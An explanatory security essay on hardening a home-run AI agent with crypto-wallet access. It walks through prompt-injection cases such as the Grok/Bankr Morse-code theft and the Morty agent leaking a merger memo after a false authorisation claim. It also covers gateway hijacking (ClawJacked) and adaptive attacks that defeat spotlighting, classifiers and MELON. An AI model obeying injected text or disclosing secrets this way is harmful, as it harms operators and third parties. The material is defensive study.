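There is little evidence that this works. In *Autonomous AI Agents With Wallet Access*, a forum thread from February 2026, one participant describes creating a token on Base whose name contained an instruction for the agent to send away its money. The agent included the name in its context, and the participant says that the attack "would have worked" on an agent with no filtering, which suggests that no money moved. Another participant reports that Claude flagged a suspicious token description, while a weaker model accepted it and recommended the maximum investment. Both reports are anecdotes without enough detail to repeat the test,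 but the route they describe is plausible because an instruction in a repository issue reaches an agent in the same way.

There is better evidence that hostile tokens can deceive ordinary trading software. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, describes an attack on the trading bot JaredFromSubway, with reported losses of about $15 million. BlockSec concluded that such bots should treat the code of unknown tokens as hostile, even when a simulated trade looks profitable. The attack involved no language model, so it isn't an example of prompt injection.

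The example agent doesn't need to read strangers' token names or memos. The software that reports the wallet's balance can identify tokens by contract address, list only those the operator has approved, and show them under names the operator chose.

### Thefts from wallets that take orders in text

Freysa, a public game in November 2024, showed that a fee doesn't keep attackers away when the prize is larger. People paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. The fee rose as the game went on, and much of the money went into the pool. The player who sent the 482nd message won about 47,000 dollars by telling the agent that the function for sending money out was for receiving it, then offering a contribution. The players had permission to try this, so it wasn't a theft.

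A real theft followed on 4 May 2026. Bankr, a service that lets people make cryptocurrency transactions by writing to a bot on X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, X's AI chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack:

1. The attacker found or placed a Bankr membership token in Grok's wallet, which gave the wallet more power to make transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says that the attacker sent the token as a gift.
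2. The attacker posted a message to Grok containing Morse code.
3. Grok translated it in a public reply, which now contained a plain instruction to Bankr's bot to send tokens.
4. The bot treated Grok's reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

Estimates of their value range from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said 80% had been returned. A group representing DRB's community disputed the account's friendly tone, saying the attacker offered the money back only after people had found his personal details.

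The transfer is on Base's public record, but the Morse code is harder to confirm because somebody deleted the original post and CryptoSlate never saw it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" for most of the steps. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar account, but its summary is marked as AI-generated and adds little independent support. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel* (2026) lists a 170,000-dollar loss at Bankr that month, presumably the same one, under compromised keys. Bankr says the cause was prompt injection, and the detailed accounts agree. The blockchain record can't show which cause is correct, because the wallet's signature would be valid in either case.

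According to Bankr, its bot correctly identified Grok's X account as the sender of the instruction, but Grok was repeating a stranger's words. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stricter block and a setting that lets users stop replies on X from triggering transactions.

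The membership token matters just as much for the example agent, because a stranger could apparently expand what a wallet could do by sending it something. Nothing that arrives in the example agent's wallet should change its permissions. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the transfer, regardless of what Grok wrote.

### Testing replay, wrong chains and expired commands

The operator can run these tests on a copy of the agent with a wallet on a test network. The first command should succeed, because if it fails, the later refusals prove nothing.

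- **Replay.** Sign a command to pay one test coin and send it. Then send the same signed command in a new transaction from a different account. Restart the gateway and send it a third time. The agent should pay once. If it pays again after the restart, the gateway is keeping used nonces only in memory.
- **Wrong chain.** Sign a new command with Base's chain number and submit it to the copy on the test network. The gateway should reject it, even though the signature is valid and the nonce is new. Repeat this with the correct chain and another agent's identity number.
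- **Expired command.** Turn the gateway off, send a command that expires in five minutes, and turn the gateway back on after ten. It should read the command and refuse to pay.
- **Wrong clock.** Repeat the previous test, but set the computer's clock back an hour before restarting. A gateway that relies only on this clock will pay. It should also compare the clock with the time of the latest block, and refuse all commands if they differ by more than a few minutes.

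## How far does running on a private machine protect the agent?

The checks on chat messages, webhooks and signed commands all happen in the gateway, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can avoid every one of them. Many people run an agent at home because they expect a private machine to prevent this. They have good reasons:

- *The operator keeps the data and keys.* A company that hosted the agent would store the operator's chat history and access tokens on its own servers, where its staff could read them. The example agent keeps them on the operator's disk.
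- *There is no shared account to break into.* One breach at a hosting company could expose all of its customers, whereas a break-in at the example agent exposes one household.
- *Strangers can't connect to the gateway.* By default, OpenClaw's gateway listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to send data to itself. Another machine can't connect to it directly.

These advantages over a hosted service are real but smaller than they look. In February 2026, researchers showed that a website could take over an agent whose gateway listened only on the loopback address.

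### ClawJacked

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes the attack that became known as ClawJacked. It starts when the operator opens a malicious web page and the browser runs the page's scripts on the operator's own computer.

Browsers normally stop a script from reading another site's responses unless that site allows it. They don't apply this rule to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time. Instead, the browser adds an `Origin` header with the address of the site running the script, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

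Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains how the attack worked:

1. The script opened a WebSocket to the gateway on the operator's computer.
2. It claimed to be OpenClaw's command-line tool. The gateway checked the `Origin` header only for clients that claimed to be its web dashboard or web chat, so it ignored the website's address.
3. The script guessed the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute and then locked the client out for five minutes, but it exempted local connections. In Luz's tests, a script made more than 300 guesses a second.
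4. The script registered as a new device. This normally requires the operator's approval, but the gateway approved local devices automatically and without a notification.

At 300 guesses a second, trying 100,000 common passwords takes about five and a half minutes. With the normal lockout, it would take about five weeks.

The script then had administrator access. It could read every conversation, give the agent tasks and change the rules for approving commands. It could also add scheduled jobs, which would keep running after the operator closed the page.

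OpenClaw's developers released a fix less than 24 hours after Oasis Security reported the problem. The Hacker News (2026) dates the release, version 2026.2.25, to 26 February. The gateway now checks the `Origin` header on all direct browser connections and limits password guesses from browsers, including those on the same machine. It also no longer pairs browser clients silently, except for its own dashboard.

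OpenClaw's operators had to install the fix themselves, and anyone who didn't stayed vulnerable, whereas a hosting company could have installed it for all its customers at once. Separate installations don't share an account, but they run the same code and so have the same flaws.

The developers' advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional". That is more accurate than the description from Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents and called OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable to hijacking from any website". The attack worked only if the gateway used a password weak enough to guess. It would have failed against a long random token, which OpenClaw's setup now generates by default. Oasis Security demonstrated the whole attack but reported no victims.

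The attacker logged in to the gateway without having to deceive the model, so a model that ignored every instruction hidden in a web page would have been just as exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* mistakenly describes the attack as indirect prompt injection.

### A local connection does not identify the operator

The gateway treated a local address as proof of identity. A connection from 127.0.0.1 shows only that some program on the same computer opened it. That program could be the operator's command-line tool, malware, or a browser running a stranger's script. In ClawJacked, it was a browser acting as a confused deputy for a website.

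Tunnels and other proxies can cause the same confusion, as OpenClaw's phone-call plugin showed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes another case in the connector for BlueBubbles, a program that gives other software access to Apple's iMessage. The connector accepted any request from the loopback address without checking the password, so strangers could send the agent forged messages through a proxy on the same machine.

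According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway no longer treats a connection as local if its headers show that a proxy forwarded it, but it still pairs direct local connections automatically. Wrong passwords from local programs cause increasingly long delays but never a lockout, because a lockout would let one faulty program block the operator's own tools. The documentation notes that these delays don't stop an attacker who opens many connections at once. The gateway does lock out browsers, but it counts wrong passwords separately for each website, so an attacker with several websites could presumably get a fresh set of guesses from each. A random token is therefore still important.

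Browsers have also become stricter about letting websites connect to programs on the same computer. QZ, whose printing software relies on these connections, warned its users that from 7 April 2026 Chrome would ask for permission before allowing them. Until then, a website could connect silently. Safari already blocked such connections from secure pages, according to Luz, while Firefox's restrictions initially covered only people who had chosen its strict privacy setting.

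Chrome's prompt would interrupt an attack like ClawJacked only if the operator refuses permission. According to a discussion in Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), some ordinary websites open local connections to detect fraud or abuse. People who see the prompt on sites they trust may get used to accepting it.

### How the gateway gave away its token

An attacker can't guess a long random token, but faulty software can still send it to them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker steal the token with a single link. OpenClaw's web dashboard accepted a gateway address from the link and connected to it immediately, sending the token stored in the browser. The loopback address gave no protection because the operator's browser made the outbound connection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* lists versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable.

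Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University, who studied 470 advisories, trace a similar flaw in the agent's tools. Some tool calls could include a `gatewayUrl`, the address of the gateway for the tool to contact. The code removed stray spaces from this address but didn't check where it led. If the model output a tool call with an attacker's address, the tool connected there and sent the gateway's token during the opening exchange.

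With the token, an attacker could log in to the gateway as an operator. The gateway could forward requests to the program that executes commands, and another flaw allowed one of those requests to replace the list of commands the host would run without asking. The attacker could add a program to the list, and the agent could then run it with full access to the operator's account.

The chain combined three flaws, each rated moderate or high, and none was enough for the attack on its own. A misdirected connection leaks a token, but an attacker still has to log in before editing the approval list. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the assumption behind each flaw was reasonable in normal use. For instance, it may have seemed harmless to let an operator who could run commands also change the rules for running them.

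To fix this, the developers restricted tools to connecting only to the local gateway or to a remote one that the operator has configured, and they stopped the gateway from forwarding requests that read or change the approval list.

There is some disagreement about how easy the address flaw was to exploit. Lutra Security's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) says it was "not a drive-by issue" for most installations, because usually only operators and trusted automation can invoke the tools. This is less reassuring for an agent that reads repository issues filed by strangers, because an instruction in an issue could lead the model to make the tool call.

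The loopback address makes the study's chain harder to complete. The attacker's server can receive the token, but if the gateway accepts only local connections, the attacker also needs a tunnel, a script in the operator's browser, or some other way to reach the gateway and use the token. Suwansathit and colleagues call the chain a complete path to remote code execution, but that seems true only for gateways the attacker can reach.

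An attacker may not need the exploit chain, because under OpenClaw's default command settings an injected instruction could request a harmful command directly. Stealing the token is more useful against an operator who has restricted the shell and relies on those restrictions.

### How many gateways are exposed to the internet?

Some operators make their gateways listen beyond the loopback address, and estimates of how many are exposed vary widely. In March 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, had found "hundreds" in a cursory search. Infosecurity Magazine cites a count of more than 40,000. Neither article gives the date or method of the scan, so the two figures can't show whether exposure was growing.

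Part of the difference could come from what the researchers counted. A scan might count every address that responds on OpenClaw's usual port, only those that return its login page, or only those that reveal private data without a password. The date of the scan also matters because OpenClaw spread quickly. Luz notes that the project's GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, rose from 9,000 to more than 100,000 in five days.

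A gateway that responds to a connection may still require a token for access. The misconfigured gateways O'Reilly described let strangers read the configuration file, including every credential the agent used. An attacker could also download months of private messages and change the agent's replies before the operator saw them.

Even a gateway that requires a login can give strangers a way to influence the agent. The Hacker News describes a flaw that let attackers write text into the logs of a gateway exposed to the internet. The agent sometimes read those logs to diagnose problems, so instructions in that text could reach it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

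A home router usually protects a gateway that accepts connections from the whole home network, but a rented server often has no such barrier. Containers can also expose the gateway, because OpenClaw's container images listen beyond the loopback address by default. If the operator also publishes the container's port, Docker can route traffic around the host's firewall rules. An operator who uses a container to protect their files could therefore unintentionally open the gateway to other machines.

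For remote access, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends keeping the gateway on the loopback address and reaching it through SSH or Tailscale, a private network service. The operator can check the setup by trying to connect to port 18789 from another device at home, then through the home's public address over mobile data, and both attempts should fail.

### What else is on the computer?

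Keeping credentials at home helps only if the home computer is safe. Besides tax returns, the files within reach of the agent's shell may include several ways to log in elsewhere:

- *Browser sessions.* After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password or a second login factor.
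- *SSH keys.* These files let the operator log in to servers and code repositories. A passphrase protects a stolen copy, but the agent may still be able to use the key if the operator has already unlocked it.
- *Stored tokens.* The example agent needs its repository token and its model provider's key while the operator is asleep. It can't wait for somebody to type a passphrase, so the tokens have to be available to software on the machine.

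Malware that collects such credentials is called an infostealer. The Hacker News reports that criminals used skills on ClawHub to spread Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs. One attacker left comments on the pages of legitimate skills, telling users to run a command if the skill didn't work. Another skill contained instructions for agents to store the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets in plain text, which would make them easier to steal.

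Without attacking the agent itself, an infostealer on the operator's computer can copy the gateway's token along with the other data it steals, then connect from that computer as an approved device. Checks on browser connections don't apply to it. Hosting the agent elsewhere would at least keep its own credentials off a computer that the operator also uses for games and email attachments.

According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's security researchers advise against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. They recommend a separate machine or virtual machine, with credentials created for the agent and no sensitive data. An old laptop would suit the example agent if the operator never logs in to personal accounts on it. A thief could still take the repository token and the 500 dollars, but not the operator's saved passwords or tax returns. A separate operating-system account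 on the same computer is cheaper but gives weaker protection.

### Local agent, remote model

If the model runs on a provider's servers, running the agent locally keeps the operator's data private only until the agent reads it. The provider receives everything in the model's context, including files and tool output. An operator who asks the agent to find one number in a tax return may therefore send the whole return to the provider.

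Running the model on the operator's computer as well removes the provider from this process, but other companies still see some of the data.

| Data | Who can read it with a remote model | Who can read it with a local model |
|---|---|---|
| A tax return that the agent opens | The operator and the model provider | The operator |
| A tax return that the agent never opens | The operator | The operator |
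| A message to the chat bot | The operator, the model provider and usually the chat platform | The operator and usually the chat platform |
| The agent's public comment on an issue | Everyone | Everyone |

A local model also needs no provider account, so an attacker has no provider key to steal and no bill to run up. However, running the model locally doesn't restrict what the agent can do with the data, and small models that fit on a home computer may be easier to manipulate.

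The program that runs a local model often listens on the loopback address too. It needs the same protection as the gateway because a web page may be able to connect to it through the operator's browser.

An operator who mainly wants to keep a few files private can do so without a local model by storing them on a device that the agent can't access. This also protects the files from injected instructions.

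## Which inputs should count as trusted, semi-trusted and untrusted?

Assigning trust by channel would misclassify some of the example agent's inputs. Chat would count as trusted because the allowlist keeps strangers out, but the operator can paste a stranger's web page into their private chat, the most trusted channel. Webhooks and on-chain messages would count as untrusted because anyone can cause one, even when an on-chain message carries a command that the operator signed.

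Each piece of text should therefore have its own trust level, based on how the gateway authenticated the sender, who wrote the words, and what action they ask for. The action matters because the same evidence can be enough for one request but not for another. A message from the operator's chat account is enough to approve a test run, but not a 500-dollar payment, since somebody may have stolen the phone.

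An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guide applies this reasoning to webhooks, telling operators to treat webhook contents as untrusted even when they come from a system the operator controls. For example, the operator's own mail server delivers emails from strangers. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses "instruction integrity" for the general requirement that every action result from an authenticated user's instruction and not from injected content.

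### What each level permits

| Level | What the text may do | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Instruct the agent, within limits that depend on how the sender proved their identity | The operator's own words |
| Semi-trusted | Choose a request from a fixed list and supply arguments that the gateway checks | The collaborators' requests |
| Untrusted | Give the agent information to read | Everything else, including text with no known author |

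The collaborators' list has two requests. The first runs the tests and takes a full commit hash. The gateway checks that the hash has 40 hexadecimal digits and that the commit is on a branch of the operator's own repository, not a fork. The second summarises new issues and takes a number of days, perhaps from 1 to 30. Neither accepts free text, because a field for "extra notes" would let a collaborator write any instruction.

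A short list of requests can still include a dangerous one. Checking the hash doesn't make the code it identifies safe, so the tests must run without access to the operator's files, the repository token or the wallet. The operator should judge each request by the worst thing it could do with arguments that pass the checks.

No request on the list should let a semi-trusted sender widen anyone's permissions, including their own. OpenClaw had a flaw that allowed this until version 2026.3.24, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026). Only programs with "admin" permission were supposed to change the channel allowlists, but the gateway didn't check for it when a program with the lesser "write" permission sent the `/allowlist` command as a chat message. An attacker whose login had only write permission could have added their own chat account to an allowlist and kept that access after losing the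 login.

Semi-trusted senders should not be allowed to change the configuration either, including scheduled jobs. For any agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends blocking the tools that change the gateway's settings, schedule jobs, and start or message other sessions. If a collaborator could schedule a daily job, the job might keep running after the operator had removed the collaborator from the allowlist.

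They also may not vouch for anyone, which includes claiming that the operator has approved something. *GreyZone* (2026) shows what can happen without this rule, in an experiment on Clawith, a system of AI agents for companies. One agent, Morty, helped ordinary members of a group chat. A private agent, Meeseeks, held a management-only memo about a merger. Members couldn't contact Meeseeks, but Morty could. An automated attacker, acting as an ordinary member, asked Morty for the memo. Morty refused in the first round, but in the fourth it accepted the attacker's claim to be authorised, and in the fifth it disclosed the bid ceiling, the contact and the deadline.

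This was a single episode, and the same model, GLM-4.7, generated the attack and ran both agents, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. But the member's account had the same permissions in round five as in round one, so if software had checked those permissions before Morty could fetch the memo, the member's claim would have made no difference.

An agent shouldn't be able to vouch for people either. Jin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got all 18 models they tested to carry out malicious requests from other agents that the models would have refused from a human. If a collaborator wants a friend to use the example agent, the operator should add the friend personally.

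Untrusted text can mislead people even if the agent treats it only as information. A stranger may open an issue claiming that a bug is already fixed, and an accurate summary will repeat the claim. The rule for untrusted text only forbids letting the issue determine which tools the agent uses or where it sends anything.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A fixed list is necessary because the agent uses the operator's authority even when it works for someone else. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy illustrates this problem with a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

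Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

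The user never had permission to change that file. The compiler, which Hardy says "serves two masters", had permission only for its own work, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject the whole directory, but some users might legitimately need to write there. Tymshare's programmers tried letting the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two.

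His solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write only where that capability allows. A user without permission to change the billing file has no capability for that file and so cannot give the compiler one.

The example agent has the same weakness if a collaborator can supply a file name when asking it to "send me the log". The agent would open the file with the operator's permissions, even if it were a tax return. With the fixed list, a collaborator can't supply a file name.

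A language model makes the problem worse because text that reaches the example agent can influence which action it takes as well as the action's target. The attacker at Tymshare could choose the file, but the compiler's code determined that it would write debugging output.

### The lowest-source rule

The agent constantly combines text from different people. If the operator asks for a summary of this week's issues, the summary contains the operator's request, the agent's wording and several strangers' claims. A simple rule gives it a level:

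level of combined text = minimum of the levels of its sources

The summary is therefore untrusted, even though the operator requested it and the agent wrote it. The operator can read it, but nothing in it may start a payment.

Kenneth Biba proposed the original version of this rule for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Most work on military computer security at the time was about keeping secrets, whereas Biba wanted to stop people from corrupting information. He gave each file an integrity level based on how much damage its sabotage could do, and gave each running program a level too. Under his *low-water mark* policy, a program's level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After program s reads file o,

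new level(s) = min(level(s), level(o))

A program may change only files at or below its current level, and it may call only other programs at or below that level.

Together, these rules stop bad information from moving to a higher level. After a program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's. It can write only at or below its own level, so any file it then changes can't rank above the one it read. This holds however many programs pass the information along.

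*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's model to agents. For illustration, trusted text is level 2, semi-trusted text is level 1 and untrusted text is level 0. The example agent starts a task for its operator at level 2. It drops to level 1 when it reads a collaborator's message, then to level 0 when it reads a stranger's issue. A payment requires level 2, so the gateway blocks it, whatever the model outputs.

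The policy can be very inconvenient because levels never rise. Biba wrote that it had "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program could lose access to files it needed and recover only by starting again. If the example agent reads one issue, it can't pay the hosting bill in the same session, even hours later.

The operator can fix this by starting a new session that contains neither the issue nor anything derived from it. Narisetty and colleagues also allow *endorsement*, in which a trusted channel authorises an action that the agent can no longer authorise itself. The operator should endorse a specific action, such as paying 20 dollars to the hosting company's address, rather than declare the whole issue trustworthy. The gateway should take the amount and address from the tool call, not from the model's description, which could be misleading.

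Biba also considered a strict policy, which prevents a program from reading anything below its level, so an agent following it could not summarise strangers' issues. His ring policy lets a program read anything and keep its level, but the program must then check the data itself. An agent that keeps all its tools after reading an issue roughly follows the ring policy, because it relies on the model to ignore any instructions in the text.

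### Classifying ten inputs

The table applies these rules to the example agent. It assumes that the gateway has already checked account identifiers and signatures.

| Input | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message that the operator typed | Trusted, except for payments and changes to settings | The operator wrote it, but a thief with the phone could send the same message |
| Web page that the operator pasted | Untrusted, although the operator's own request stays trusted | The operator chose the page but didn't write it |
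| Collaborator's request | Semi-trusted | The collaborator may use the two requests on the list |
| Group message | Semi-trusted from the operator or a collaborator, otherwise untrusted | Other members' text may be in the same context, and the whole group can see the reply |
| Relayed message | Untrusted if strangers can write through the relay, otherwise semi-trusted at most | The relay controls the information about who wrote it |
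| Label that a maintainer added to an issue | Semi-trusted, for one fixed task | GitHub identifies who added the label, but the issue's text is still a stranger's |
| Stranger's issue | Untrusted | GitHub's signature shows where it came from but gives its author no authority |
| Command that the operator signed | Trusted, for the exact action in the signed fields | The signature covers the action, amount, recipient and expiry |
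| Token name | Untrusted | Anyone can create a token and choose its name |
| The agent's own notes | The lowest level of anything the agent had read in that session | The agent may have copied or paraphrased an attacker's text |

The rule for pasted pages is the hardest to enforce, because the gateway receives a single message from the operator's account and can't detect where the operator's words end and the pasted text begins. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a system that trusts everything a user enters will mislabel pasted text from the start, and every later check will rely on that label. The operator could send outside material only as files or forwarded messages and configure the gateway to treat both as untrusted, but will probably sometimes forget and paste the text instead.

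The gateway also needs a rule for text with no label. Narisetty and colleagues report that in FIDES, a system that attaches trust labels to an agent's data, text counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled text as untrusted is safer, although the agent will then sometimes refuse a legitimate request.

Labels are useful because they let a maintainer start a task without writing to the agent. The gateway could match the label "summarise" to one task and ignore all other labels. It shouldn't pass the label's name to the model as an instruction, because a collaborator who can create labels could then put any request in the name.

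A note the agent wrote should be untrusted if the gateway has no record of what the agent had read when it wrote the note. The agent's notes may seem more trustworthy than they are because the agent wrote them, but Jin and colleagues warn that an agent can save an injected instruction as a user preference, which then influences later conversations after the original text has gone.

### The dispute over one boundary per gateway

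OpenClaw's developers don't offer a security boundary that corresponds to the semi-trusted level. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools, so OpenClaw supports only one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per gateway. The developers close security reports that assume hostile users on the same gateway, as well as those that consist only of prompt injection.

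Giving the collaborators their own agent on the same gateway wouldn't separate them from the operator. By default, any agent running outside a sandbox can read, search and message every other agent's sessions, including other people's conversations. An operator can restrict this, but the developers don't regard the default as a vulnerability. They also describe the gateway's named operator roles as guardrails for collaboration, not as a way to isolate people from each other.

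Critics answer that people want agents partly for use in shared channels, and that agents read strangers' text in any case. Jin and colleagues say that OpenClaw's value depends on working across channels and sessions, but that this also lets an attack spread between them. They argue that OpenClaw breaks the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of these things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. OpenClaw, they say, does all three by design.

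Some of the critics' examples involve no other users. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an owner who asks an agent to research a topic and write social media posts about it. A page in the search results contains hidden instructions that could make the agent publish the owner's secrets in a post. This is a reasonable objection, although Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so benefits from alarm about agents. A separate gateway for each person would not prevent the attack, because only the owner messages the agent.

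Even a team whose members trust each other may need some separation. Jin and colleagues imagine a student who tells a laboratory's shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. Another student later asks, without malicious intent, who is free that day, and the agent uses the private information in its answer.

OpenClaw's developers are right that it is hard to separate people inside one agent. *ClawSafety* (2026) summarises a main finding of *Agents of Chaos* as being that agents cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from other people's. Separate operating-system accounts or computers give much stronger protection than relying on a model to keep track of who may do what. The developers are also right that they often learn nothing new from another successful prompt injection, since they already assume that attackers can manipulate the model.

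They accept some reports about permissions, such as the `/allowlist` flaw. According to the advisory on GitLab, that flaw qualified because it showed a real mismatch between the write and admin permissions and didn't depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway.

The critics are right that controlling who can message an agent doesn't control what it reads. OpenClaw's own earlier guide also says that "the sender is not the only threat surface". Suwansathit and colleagues make the related point that many trust assumptions in OpenClaw's code would be defensible in a closed system but fail when the software is open to outside input.

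OpenClaw's default configuration breaks the Rule of Two, but its hardened configuration blocks the shell and file tools, which removes much of the agent's access to sensitive systems. Jin and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that OpenClaw breaks the rule by design.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating whom to trust and what text to trust as one problem. Separate gateways work well for separating people, but each gateway still needs rules for untrusted text.

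The example agent's operator could follow OpenClaw's advice by giving the collaborators a second gateway on an old laptop. It would need no wallet or private files, and it could read the public repository without a token. The collaborators would share full authority over an agent with little worth stealing except its model account, which should have a spending cap. This is probably safer than enforcing the fixed list on the main computer, but the operator would have to maintain two installations. An operator who keeps everything on one gateway has to enforce the list in software, outside the model.

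### Identity, then scope, then model

OpenClaw's developers recommend that the operator secure the agent by first deciding who can talk to it, then where it can act and with which tools. They recommend considering the model last and limiting the damage it can cause, on the assumption that somebody will manipulate it.

The order makes sense because an allowlist stops most strangers predictably and with little effort, while a model's resistance to manipulation is much less certain. According to OpenClaw, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The attacker then doesn't need a clever prompt, and a better model may not help if it has no reason to think the request is wrong.

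In the earlier example, a collaborator asks for a summary of an issue in which a stranger has told the agent to empty the wallet. If the operator has limited the agent to reading issues and writing a reply for this task, no money is lost even if the model follows the stranger's instruction. If the agent can still use the wallet, the operator has to rely on the model to refuse.

Scope is the first real defence against text inside an issue or a web page, because the identity check never examines that text's author. But OpenClaw's defaults are much stricter about identity than about scope. Pairing stops unknown senders on most chat channels, while the agent can run commands on the host without asking for approval. By default, an agent with the message tool can also write to other conversations and chat platforms. The developers say the command setting is intentional because they designed it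 for one trusted operator. An operator whose agent reads strangers' text should restrict both command execution and messaging to other conversations and platforms.

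## Can the model itself tell instructions from untrusted content?

A model often can, but not reliably enough to be the agent's only protection. Developers try to make it more reliable by training it to rank its sources, marking untrusted text, and screening text with a separate classifier. How well these methods appear to work depends heavily on how hard testers try to break them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop users from getting harmful information from a model. Earlier tests had mostly replayed a fixed set of known attacks, or used general-purpose attack software with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.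 In one of their methods, a language model proposes variations on an attack, software tries each one against the defended agent, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Their tests of agents used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates workplace software, so the tools were not live. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Their success rates therefore don't estimate a stranger's chance of succeeding in a single attempt.

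### Training the model to rank its sources

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the parts of a model's input by priority. The system's instructions usually come first, then the user's, then text from tools and web pages. During training, developers show the model examples in which a lower-ranking part contradicts a higher-ranking one, and reward it for following the higher one.

A repository issue reaches the trained model between tokens that mark it as a tool result. Ranking instructions by source works only if the model treats the issue's text as a tool result and detects that an instruction in it conflicts with what the operator wants.

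An attacker can interfere with both steps. The automated attacker that Nasr and colleagues built usually beat training-based defences by imitating system-level instructions. One such defence, MetaSecAlign, let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Recognising a conflict is difficult because bug reports often contain instructions that the operator wants the agent to follow. For example, the agent may have to run the commands listed in an issue to investigate a crash. Developers can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result without making it much less useful, so an attacker can ask for something that looks like a normal part of the task.

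The hierarchy also ranks parts of the input, not the people who wrote them. If the gateway passes on both the operator's and the collaborators' messages as user messages, training gives the model no basis for putting the operator's first.

### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft researchers developed *spotlighting*, which makes untrusted text look different from the rest of the model's input. One version puts markers at both ends of the text, and another puts a special character between the words. The system's instructions tell the model not to obey text marked this way. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a detection tool called Prompt Shields.

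OpenClaw wraps external content similarly, with a security notice and a pair of randomly named tags. If the name were always the same, a stranger could type the closing tag in the middle of an issue, and everything after it would appear to be outside the untrusted section. The software generates the name after the issue is written, so the stranger can't know which closing tag to type.

However, an attack can work from inside the tags, because the model still reads the text between them. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, about 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past spotlighting, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. The results were similar for *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. One successful attack used a false access policy that required the agent to invite a new person to a Slack workspace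 before it could continue. Repeating the request doesn't help against this attack, because the invitation appears to be a step in completing the request.

These results don't cover OpenClaw's own tags, which differ in detail. But even with those tags, OpenClaw's threat model rates the likelihood of indirect injection as high.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that scores how closely a text resembles a prompt injection. Software blocks any text that scores above a threshold before it reaches the agent's model, and passes the rest through unchanged.

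Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers against adapted attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker received the classifier's score after each attempt. Somebody filing issues for the example agent would not see those scores, but could practise in private on any classifier that is free to download.

One of the successful texts claimed that a new company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. It looks like an ordinary office note, and a classifier has no way to check whether the policy exists. A lower threshold would catch more of these texts but also block more genuine ones. Bug reports are especially likely to be blocked because so many contain commands.

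A detector called MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the text in those results probably caused it. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. Attackers who did know raised the rate to 95% by adding a condition that told the model to behave normally if it was only summarising.

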